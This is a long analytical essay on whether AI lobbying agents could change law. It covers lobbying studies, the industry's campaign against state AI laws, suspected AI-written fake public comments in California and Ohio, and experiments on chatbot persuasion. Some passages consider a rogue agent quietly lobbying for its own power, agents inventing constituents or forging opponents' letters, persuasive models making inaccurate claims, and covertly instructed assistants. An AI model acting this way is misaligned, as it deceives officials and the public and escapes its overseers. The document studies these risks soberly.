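Two other results are discouraging for AI lobbyists. The officials rated each organisation's technical knowledge on a five-point scale, and a rating one point higher was associated with a gain of only two or three points in success. This association was not always statistically significant. The officials already considered most organisations highly knowledgeable, so an agent's expertise might not stand out. Having more organisations on the same side did not increase success and may have slightly reduced it.

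That last result conflicts with Klüver's. The studies measured success differently, and Dür and colleagues also adjusted for how far each organisation's position was from the Commission's. If large coalitions succeed by changing the Commission's position early on, this adjustment would hide some of their effect. Klüver also found no difference between companies and citizen groups, whereas Dür and colleagues found a clear one. The European evidence therefore does not establish how much a larger coalition helps, let alone how much a coalition assembled by an agent would.

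### Which goals could stay quiet

An AI agent would do best with requests that matter a lot to its principal and that hardly anyone else notices, such as changes to a legal definition. California's 2025 law on advanced AI places its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies. Leaving out affiliates could free some developers from those duties, and few voters would hear of it.

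| Goal | Who would probably notice | Could it stay quiet? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing which AI systems a law covers | Specialists and rival companies | Often |
| An exemption for research or internal use | Regulators and groups that follow the law closely | Often, until an accident involves it |
| Conditions in government procurement | Competing suppliers | From the public, but rarely from rivals |
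| Who must prove fault in a lawsuit | Trial lawyers, insurers and consumer groups | Sometimes, until there is a sympathetic victim |
| Cancelling state AI laws | Governors, state legislators and attorneys general | No |
| Permission for a large data centre | People who live nearby | Rarely |
| Legal personhood for AI | Almost everyone | No |

These groupings are judgements rather than measurements, and an issue can move from one group to the other. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) treats salience as something people create rather than a fixed property of an issue. An exemption that has drawn little attention for years can become front-page news after one death. The use of an AI lobbyist could also attract coverage, since many newspapers that would ignore a change in the definition of "developer" would report that an AI system had lobbied for it.

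Lobbies have more opportunities to influence agency rules without public attention than to influence votes in Congress that way. Haeder and Yackee argue that the White House's review of draft regulations gives lobbies another chance to change them, especially when different groups agree. A rogue agent would have the strongest reason to prefer lobbying that draws little attention. But people would notice most of the goals that would give an AI system lasting power of its own, such as the right to own property.

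### The AI industry's campaign against state laws

The AI industry has had plenty of human lobbyists. For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying reports for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI regulation, published the results.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported work on AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 |
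| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
| Organisations they represented | 304 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyists who reported work on data centres | 68 | 406 |

The 2025 figure is nearly seven lobbyists for every member of Congress. When each lobbyist is counted once per client, 82% represented companies or corporate trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91, Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55.

These numbers exaggerate the effort devoted to AI, because a lobbyist who mentioned it once counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. For example, cainhillier's *Feeling the Elephant* cites a report from late 2024 showing that Microsoft paid one firm $60,000 to lobby on AI, cloud computing, privacy, government surveillance and several other subjects. The report does not divide the money among these subjects or name the offices that the lobbyists contacted. The figures also omit some work, such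 as efforts by data centre companies to influence energy regulators.

The industry's most ambitious request was for Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. The party's leaders and the president were determined to pass the bill, and adding a measure to such a bill is the usual way to get it past veto points. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

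The quiet part of the campaign worked, but then people noticed. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, and musicians who wanted to keep state laws against AI imitations of their voices. Companies were also divided, since Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed the moratorium. Supporters in the Senate tied it to federal broadband money, then tried to save it with a shorter, five-year version that had more exceptions. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

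The margin overstates the defeat. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to fail, and even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, voted to remove it. But the opposing coalition closely resembled the kind that Junk found effective on busy issues. Its members had very different interests, and many were powerful Republicans whom Republican senators could not easily dismiss.

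The industry's allies kept trying. Cruz said in September that the idea was "not at all dead", and late in the year House leaders considered adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill, another bill that Congress almost always passes. They dropped it after opposition from both parties. On December 11, 2025, President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds from states that had them.

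As with the generic AIDS drugs in the 98-issue study, an ally in the White House achieved something the lobby could not get through Congress. But the industry got much less than it had asked Congress for, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law and the next president can withdraw it.

Tanglis and O'Grady argue that the growing number of lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Congress had passed no substantial AI regulation by early 2026. This may be the industry's greatest success, but Congress also fails to act on most issues that don't attract thousands of lobbyists. We don't know what Congress would have done without the lobbying, so we can't tell how much of the inaction the lobbying caused.

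### Elections and data centres

The industry also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mainly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future, funded partly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It favoured candidates who wanted light national rules in place of state laws. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

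An AI company paid for part of the opposition to other AI companies, which is unusual for counter-mobilisation. This suggests that the AI industry's overall position may be a poor guide to what any one company's agents would lobby for.

The midterms gave mixed evidence of what the industry's money could do. Democrats did well, and the industry's spending did not keep out the four critics of giveaways to technology billionaires whom Schneier and Sanders list. But a super PAC that backs likely winners can have an impressive record without changing any results. It can also lose a race and still frighten other legislators into avoiding the subject. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and the industry's other critics in Congress probably noticed. Only later votes in Congress could show whether spending has deterred legislators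 in this way.

The results on data centres were much clearer. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The news site Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

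These votes were hard for a lobby to win. The downsides fell on people who could see the site, and voters decided directly, so there was no committee chair to persuade. But the places that voted were not a random sample, because opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win. Companies can also often build somewhere else, so a developer that lost all 41 votes might still get most of the electricity and land it needed.

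Together, the campaigns support Culpepper's view that wealth is a weaker advantage once an issue is public. They also fit the general record of challengers. But they are not a test of AI lobbying agents, because people chose the goals, held the meetings and made the compromises, even if some of them used AI to draft their letters.

The industry already had enough of the labour that agents would supply, so more of it would probably not have saved the moratorium, but better judgement might have helped. An agent that had read the states' laws and the governors' past statements could have warned in May that Republican governors would object, and suggested asking for something smaller, such as a common definition of "AI developer" across federal programmes. That would have been worth less to the companies than a ten-year ban on state laws, but it would have given 40 attorneys general much less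 reason to write to Congress.

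## Whether machine-written letters and comments move officials

Letters from voters are among the easiest parts of lobbying to automate. In an afternoon, an AI agent could write a different letter for every household in a district. The letters would help its side only if officials believed them and then acted differently. Researchers have mostly studied those two steps separately.

### Whether officials can tell

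In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether state legislators would answer letters written by GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave GPT-3 these letters as examples and had it write 100 more for each position on each issue. A program then sent more than 7,000 legislators a total of 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3. Kreps and Kriner describe the design in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

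Legislators answered 17.3% of the emails written by students and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). The two rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3's rate was slightly higher on education, though that could be chance, and about four percentage points lower on the other three issues.

Some of the machine-written letters were obvious fakes. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father. Other letters lacked any local detail, and some legislators said their districts were so small that they could spot a fake from the name alone. Today's models rarely contradict themselves so plainly and can look up local details, so the gap would probably be smaller now, although an invented name could still give a letter away in a small district.

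The students were not the legislators' constituents either, so the experiment compared two kinds of imitation constituent letters and did not measure how real ones would have done. Kreps and Kriner used replies to measure credibility, because a busy office would presumably ignore a clearly robotic letter. But a reply doesn't show that the letter affected a legislator's vote. Replying takes an aide a few minutes, and an office may send the same polite paragraph to everyone who writes about guns, including people it disagrees with.

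### Whether real constituents change votes

Two experiments by Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, did measure votes. In the first, a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire asked its supporters to email some of 120 state legislators, chosen at random. The emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, Bergan says in MSUToday's *Ask the expert*. Each targeted legislator received only about three emails on average, according to *Writing your representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An effect from so few emails is more plausible in New Hampshire, where each legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

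The second experiment, Bergan and Cole's *Call Your Legislator* (2014), covered all 148 Michigan legislators and a 2011 bill requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill, and put those who agreed to help straight through to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The study found no detectable difference between targets of 22, 33 and 65 calls, but it was too small to rule one out.

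Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents on most issues that a handful of calls may be enough to influence their votes. He expects smaller effects on publicised or partisan issues. Members of Congress also get far more mail than state legislators. According to *Writing your representatives*, they received about 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so 22 calls would hardly stand out.

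Expert advice did worse in a similar test. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments with three professional lobbyists in two state legislatures and finds no significant effect on legislators' positions. The lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, so the experiments provide little evidence about long relationships. But they suggest that contact from a few voters may help a campaign more than a good briefing, at least on low-profile bills in state legislatures.

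An AI agent could do the Michigan consulting firm's job cheaply and without deceiving anyone, by finding people who already agree with its principal and helping them to call. The number of people willing to act limits what this can achieve. In a 2019 experiment involving 119,362 people, a British anti-Brexit group sent emails urging supporters to write to their MPs. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues found that only 3.4% of those who got an email wrote to their MP, even though they were committed supporters and Brexit was the biggest issue of the year.

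More persuasive messages would not necessarily raise that number. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide for campaigners, describes a study by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline that emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Adding a paragraph on the threat to food or health moved readers' opinions towards the campaign but made them 13% to 15% less likely to sign its petition. An agent could at least detect this drop by counting signatures.

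*Writing your representatives* estimates that 19,000 messages would give a campaign about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. This extrapolates a long way from two experiments on state bills. But if the estimate is roughly right, and 3.4% of people respond, an agent would have to contact about 560,000 sympathisers to get that 1% chance. Inventing constituents would be much quicker than recruiting real ones, which gives campaigns a strong motive to do it.

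### Twenty thousand emails in southern California

The best-known suspected case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules for gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules set manufacturers a target for electric heat pumps of 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, with a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance sold. Staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

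The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Two members who opposed them wrote that the board had not voted down a regulation against its staff's advice in more than 25 years (Orange County Board of Supervisors, *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, 2025).

Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that has advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer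 questions about who paid for the campaign.

The agency's staff doubted the emails and contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. If those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, because people who had never heard of the agency may have been more likely to answer, out of alarm, or more likely to delete its message as junk.

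Several messages in different people's names also came from the same CiviClick address, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written.

The number of emails is weaker evidence of fraud. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% of them responded, which is close to the rate in the British experiment.

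Nobody has established what part AI played. Clevinger said CiviClick did not use AI in this campaign, although the company sells AI tools that personalise messages. A Sierra Club adviser told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of this denial. Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that many people think AI agents affected the vote, but no published evidence shows that an agent was involved.

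### Whether the emails decided the vote

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that the platform had made "the ultimate difference". But consultants benefit from such claims, and so do environmental groups, which would rather attribute their loss to fake emails than to public opinion.

The board had plenty of other reasons to vote no:

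- Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, had warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court.
- A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.
- By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Takemura reports that the gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to write, testify and pass resolutions.
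- Many of the roughly 250 people who joined the board meeting worried about cost. The two opposing members put the total at $7 billion.

Those two members, Janet Nguyen and Carlos Rodriguez, also wrote that they knew immediately that their constituents opposed the rules and that they had worked to rouse opposition themselves. The emails therefore probably didn't change their votes. Two of the other five opponents would have had to switch their votes for the rules to pass.

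If the emails had the same effect as the calls in Michigan, they would have moved one or two of the 12 votes, roughly enough to change the outcome. But the Michigan calls came from real people and concerned a bill that drew little attention, while this was a public fight in which mayors and a federal prosecutor were also contacting the board. The emails may well have helped defeat the rules, but the evidence does not show that the rules would have passed without them.

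The defeat was also only partial for supporters of the rules. The board sent the rules back to a committee, and in October 2026 it added $60 million to a rebate scheme for people who replace gas heaters, according to *South Coast AQMD Boosts Funding for Heat Pump Rebate Program* (2026).

### The Bay Area and Ohio

A similar fight in northern California had a different result. In 2023 the Bay Area's air regulator adopted a rule to phase out most gas water heaters as owners replaced them, starting in January 2027. The regulator received emails opposing the rule, and in spring 2026 its staff recommended a one-year delay. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 of the emails came from a software company that uses AI and was working for the Bay Area Council, a business group. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle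 that they had never written. Chevron, a member of the council, gave it about $150,000 during the campaign, but the council would not say what the money was for.

On November 4, 2026, after the press exposed the emails, the board voted 16 to 1 to keep the rule but delay it until January 2028. It also exempted low-income owners and homes without enough space or electrical capacity. Up to half of owners may be able to avoid the switch, according to CalMatters' *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters gives Bay Area homeowners* (2026). In the Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026), the board's chair said that members had raised real questions about cost in May and that the changes addressed them.

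Supporters of the rule had organised too. Bay Area Clean Air's web form, *Standard Sign On*, invited residents to join thousands of others and promised to deliver each name and message to the board. The council had claimed victory when staff recommended the delay, and the Sierra Club claimed victory in *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) when the rule survived. Both sides organised mass messages, and there was also a sensible argument about cost, so there is no way to tell how much the suspect emails achieved. They did not stop the rule, but their sponsor still got the delay it wanted even though the emails had been exposed.

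Fake comments may also work indirectly. Open Road Renewables wanted to build Crossroads, a $98 million solar farm in Morrow County, Ohio. Its executive Doug Herling found at least 34 comments opposing the project whose authors had apparently given false names or falsely claimed to live in the county. Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026) could match only one of the 34 names to the stated town, and a message to that person's email address bounced. Nobody has alleged that AI wrote the comments.

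After removing false, anonymous and duplicate comments, Herling calculated that 78% of the remaining commenters supported the project. Support was 58% among commenters from the county and 44% among those from the three townships where it would be built. Herling's employer had an obvious interest in the result, but even by this count local people were divided.

In early December 2025, staff at Ohio's power siting board recommended approving the solar farm, partly because one township, Cardington, had stayed neutral. Three days later a Cardington trustee changed sides, and the township voted 2 to 1 to oppose the project. The staff then reversed their recommendation, and one staff member could cite no specific reason except that vote. In March 2026 the board refused the permit. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged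 the suspicious comments but deferred to the local governments.

Discarding every fake comment would therefore not have changed the board's stated reason. Herling argued that opponents had exaggerated public hostility for months to win over local officials. If so, any deception had its effect before the board looked at the comments. This is plausible but unproven. The board might have refused Crossroads anyway, since in June 2026 it also rejected another project, Sloopy Solar, citing unanimous opposition from local governments (WYSU, *Western Ohio solar project rejected by state regulator, another withdraws plans*, 2026).

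### Why cheap letters lose their value

Letters, like broad coalitions, impress officials partly because they take effort. Someone who spends an evening writing about a zoning rule probably cares about it and may remember it at the next election. A letter that software wrote for a fraction of a cent is not evidence of either.

Suppose an office thinks there is a 20% chance that voters in its district care about a bill, and then it receives 50 letters about the bill. In the first row below, letters take effort to write. In the second, software writes them with almost no effort, and some campaign sends 50 convincing letters on half of all bills, whether or not voters care.

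| | Chance of 50 letters if voters care | Chance if they do not | Office's estimate after 50 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters take effort | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Letters are almost free | 80% | 53% | 28% |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Once fakes are common, 50 letters barely change what the office believes, even if real voters wrote all of them.

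Email started this process before language models existed. In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, Cluverius (2017) surveyed state legislators and found that a larger volume of messages did not change how they responded on high-salience issues and made them less responsive on low-salience ones. Cluverius argues that trust in the source now matters more than volume. The Public Affairs Council gives advocacy professionals the same advice in *High-Volume Messaging 'No Longer Works'*.

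This is compatible with Bergan's results. On an issue that gets little attention, legislators would see three emails from local people as new information, but 3,000 as an organized campaign. Legislators might also say in a survey that they ignore mass mail when it does affect them. But if both findings hold, an agent would do better to send each legislator a few believable messages than to send as many as it could.

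Letters and comments lose their value gradually, because offices have to learn how common fakes have become. Until they do, a campaign can exploit the trust that real letters built up. The best target is a small agency that usually gets five comments and has never seen a flood of them, and South Coast in 2025 was close to this. The advantage should shrink as more campaigns are exposed.

Officials will probably discount letters they disagree with more than letters they agree with. In surveys by Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes, officials rated an imaginary constituent who disagreed with them as less knowledgeable than one who agreed. Suspecting that a machine wrote a letter gives officials another excuse to ignore opinions they dislike. Bergan and two colleagues found that citing a study made a disagreeing writer seem better informed, but AI can easily add a citation to every letter, so citations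 may lose this effect.

### What offices have done about it

Officials used to spot mass-produced comments by looking for repetition, but a language model can make every one different. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received 21.7 million. One campaign against net neutrality produced more than eight million of them, and a single student on the other side produced about seven million. Only 6% of the comments were unique, so the manipulation was easy to see.

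Software that detects machine-written text is a poor replacement. Kreps and Kriner reported accuracy of close to 90% in 2023. If 50 of 1,000 letters are machine-written and the detector is right about 90% of each kind, it will flag 45 of them, plus 95 that people wrote. It would also flag letters from residents who used a chatbot to help express their own views, and miss a forged letter that a human typed. Officials usually need to know whether the named person exists and agreed to the message.

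Some public bodies have restricted how people can write to them. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals about access to environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026 and now takes them only by web form or post. Staff were receiving long AI-written submissions full of errors, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). The form has a word limit, but one official pointed out that people could still paste AI text into it, and an agent that can use a browser could fill it in.

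Identity checks deal with the problem more directly. South Coast is considering a secure portal and human verification for every comment. It might want to check beforehand because 167 of the 172 people never answered when it tried to check afterwards. Planning experts have suggested asking for a ZIP code, which residents could easily provide but an agent could just as easily look up. Checking names against an electoral roll would stop campaigns from inventing people, but not from using real names without permission, as seems to have happened in both parts of California.

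Replying to senders to check whether messages are real works better in small jurisdictions. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails. An agent could avoid this by supplying email addresses it controlled and replying as the supposed senders, but the official's obvious next step would then be to phone them or invite them to a meeting.

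California's Senate Bill 1159, introduced in February 2026, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments and would make clear that an AI system is not a "member of the public". The bill would settle what an agency may do with a comment from a disclosed AI agent, but it would not help the agency identify undisclosed ones. Ohio has done little about its fake comments, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

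Fees are the one defence that makes letters costly to send again. An appeal to the Irish commissioner costs €50, a charge that applied to ordinary appeals anyway. At that price, 20,000 comments would cost €1 million, which would deter pranksters and most small groups but would be a minor expense for a gas industry fighting a rule that it thinks will cost $7 billion. A fee high enough to deter the industry would also deter nearly all residents.

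### Who loses when letters stop counting

People who had no practical way to take part except by letter will lose out first. Planning Magazine quotes Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, as saying that online comments mattered because they brought in carers, shift workers and people with disabilities who could not attend a meeting. Irish officials worried about appellants who were not "tech savvy", and the office kept postal appeals and offered help to disabled people. Each extra check will put off some honest writers, while a paid campaign can assign someone to get through it.

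Groups that officials do not already know also lose out. If officials go by whether they trust the sender instead of how many messages they receive, a new tenants' group will have trouble proving that its members exist. Kriner expects legislators to rely more on polls and town meetings. Polls are reasonably hard to fake but rarely cover narrow regulations such as a water-heater rule, and meetings favour people with free evenings and strong feelings.

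A lobby with good access to officials might even gain from the collapse of the comment system, since its opponents often depend on the number of letters and comments they can send. If the lobby forged letters in its opponents' name, even fakes too crude to persuade anyone could be enough to make an office distrust the real letters on that side, although being caught would seriously harm the lobby.

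An AI lobbying agent's most durable approach is probably to work through people officials cannot easily ignore. South Coast's board heard from nearly 40 local governments, and Ohio's board deferred to township trustees, one of whom changed the outcome in Cardington. A client agent could recruit councillors by drafting a suitable resolution for each of 40 councils and finding a member likely to propose it. But each councillor would have to defend the resolution in public, so this would be much slower than sending 20,000 emails.

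## Whether AI persuasion of voters can change law

Officials discount letters when they doubt that real voters wrote them. An AI lobbying agent could avoid this problem by changing voters' opinions, so that the pressure on legislators is genuine. In experiments, a conversation with an AI system changes opinions more than a campaign advertisement or a skilled human does. But few voters have such conversations, most of the effect fades within months, and legislators often don't notice small shifts in opinion.

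### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasion effect, which is the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation, averaged 9.4 points across versions of the experiment. This is an average shift along the scale, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

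A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message that the same model wrote. An agent that only produces leaflets and advertisements would therefore lose much of AI's advantage.

Personal information about the participant added less than half a point to the effect, which suggests that tailoring messages to ordinary voters helps less than believers in AI lobbying expect. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more, raising the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Groups with little money could therefore have persuasive agents too, and a lobby that used one should expect its opponents to do the same.

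The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but those claims were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. A lobby that used such a system would risk embarrassment if a journalist talked to it and reported the false claims.

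### AI against advertisements, debaters and canvassers

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI persuasion with what campaigns already do. Its two experiments tested seven models with 19,145 participants. They measured whether participants supported a policy, so the effects are changes in the share of supporters.

| Issue | Effect of a campaign advertisement | Average effect of a chatbot |
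|---|---|---|
| Letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition | 13.5 points | 20.3 points |
| Opposing a $15 minimum wage | 5.9 points | 13.6 points |

Only the immigration comparison is a direct test. The minimum-wage advertisement failed to play, so the researchers adjusted a result from an earlier study to fit their participants. In the second experiment, which covered both issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8.

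The chatbot conversations also took longer than the advertisements, which lasted 30 to 60 seconds. A typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The advertisements may well have changed more minds per minute of voters' attention, which campaigns are usually short of.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found AI more persuasive than human experts in experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on the 0 to 100 scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

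The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage only when it was limited to about the debaters' message length and writing speed. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54.

The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information the AI can deliver. That advantage is less useful in direct lobbying. A former aide with 15 minutes in a senator's office can't recite 300 words in reply to every question, even if an AI system supplies them. The experiments also didn't test spoken conversation or persuaders whom the listener already knew and trusted.

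AI also did better than professional canvassers. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it 5.9 points more than they did. In a separate test, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Because participants were giving away money they had just received, the result is weak evidence about whether AI could raise the large donations that help lobbies get meetings.

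### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the researchers contacted participants in the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months, 2,782 rated their opinions a second time. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later.

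An election campaign can limit how much its persuasion fades by contacting people in the last week. A lobby usually can't, because it rarely knows when its bill will get a vote. The campaign to repeal the telephone tax waited months for Senate floor time, and by then most of the shift in opinion it had produced in the spring might have faded. An agent could talk to the same voters every month, but nobody has shown that repeated conversations sustain the effect, or that voters would put up with them.

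### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Nearly all these participants were paid to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

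After 3,160 people had used an AI assistant normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group kept the ordinary assistant. The third group also kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

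On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On an index of three questions, the hidden campaign had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

The main difficulty was finding occasions to raise basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news summary and suggested money topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw the message, and basic income came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations. The researchers had chosen basic income because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. Abortion, by comparison, came up in 0.04% of conversations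 on the platform.

The hidden message had little effect even on people who saw it, so its rarity does not fully explain the weak result. For those people, the estimated effect was about twice the group average but less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The passages naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the assistant more openings saw more than twice as many persuasive messages as others, but their views did not change any more.

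Users in the first group were also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would presumably lose more users.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the instructions were cautious and the researchers had not trained the models to persuade. But the researchers also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so 1 point over eight weeks may be too high an estimate for a heated national issue.

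### What campaigns got from AI in 2026

Political scientists already had reasons to expect small effects outside experiments like these. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and other contact by real campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. When campaigns contacted people long before the election, measurements taken immediately afterward did show persuasion, but the effect had disappeared by election day.

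That result concerns choices between a Republican and a Democrat, which most voters make by party. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where party labels give less guidance. Most issues that lobbies work on are more like ballot measures, because few voters have heard of them and neither party has told its supporters what to think. So zero is probably too low an estimate for lobbying, though it shows that effects measured in a survey can disappear in a real campaign.

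In 2026, campaigns tried using AI to text with voters. A person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to restrict data centres, but his campaign used the chatbots.

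The best public figures on how often voters reply to AI texts come from Wisconsin, where a group supporting Chris Taylor for the state Supreme Court used an AI assistant to text undecided voters. The assistant reached more than 1.1 million people, and over 10,000 of them (about 1%) responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so we can't tell from the result whether the texts helped.

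Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is also about 1% of texts sent. The company says 5% to 10% of people respond, perhaps a higher rate because it texts each person several times, and that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. Response rates could fall as more campaigns use AI texting. One Ohio voter told NPR that she got up to five political texts a day and that they made her "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks AI will not rescue a channel people already hate.

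AI-made advertisements seem to have done no better. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the ads did not sway voters in the midterms, and that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use them. James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas though he was among the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings).

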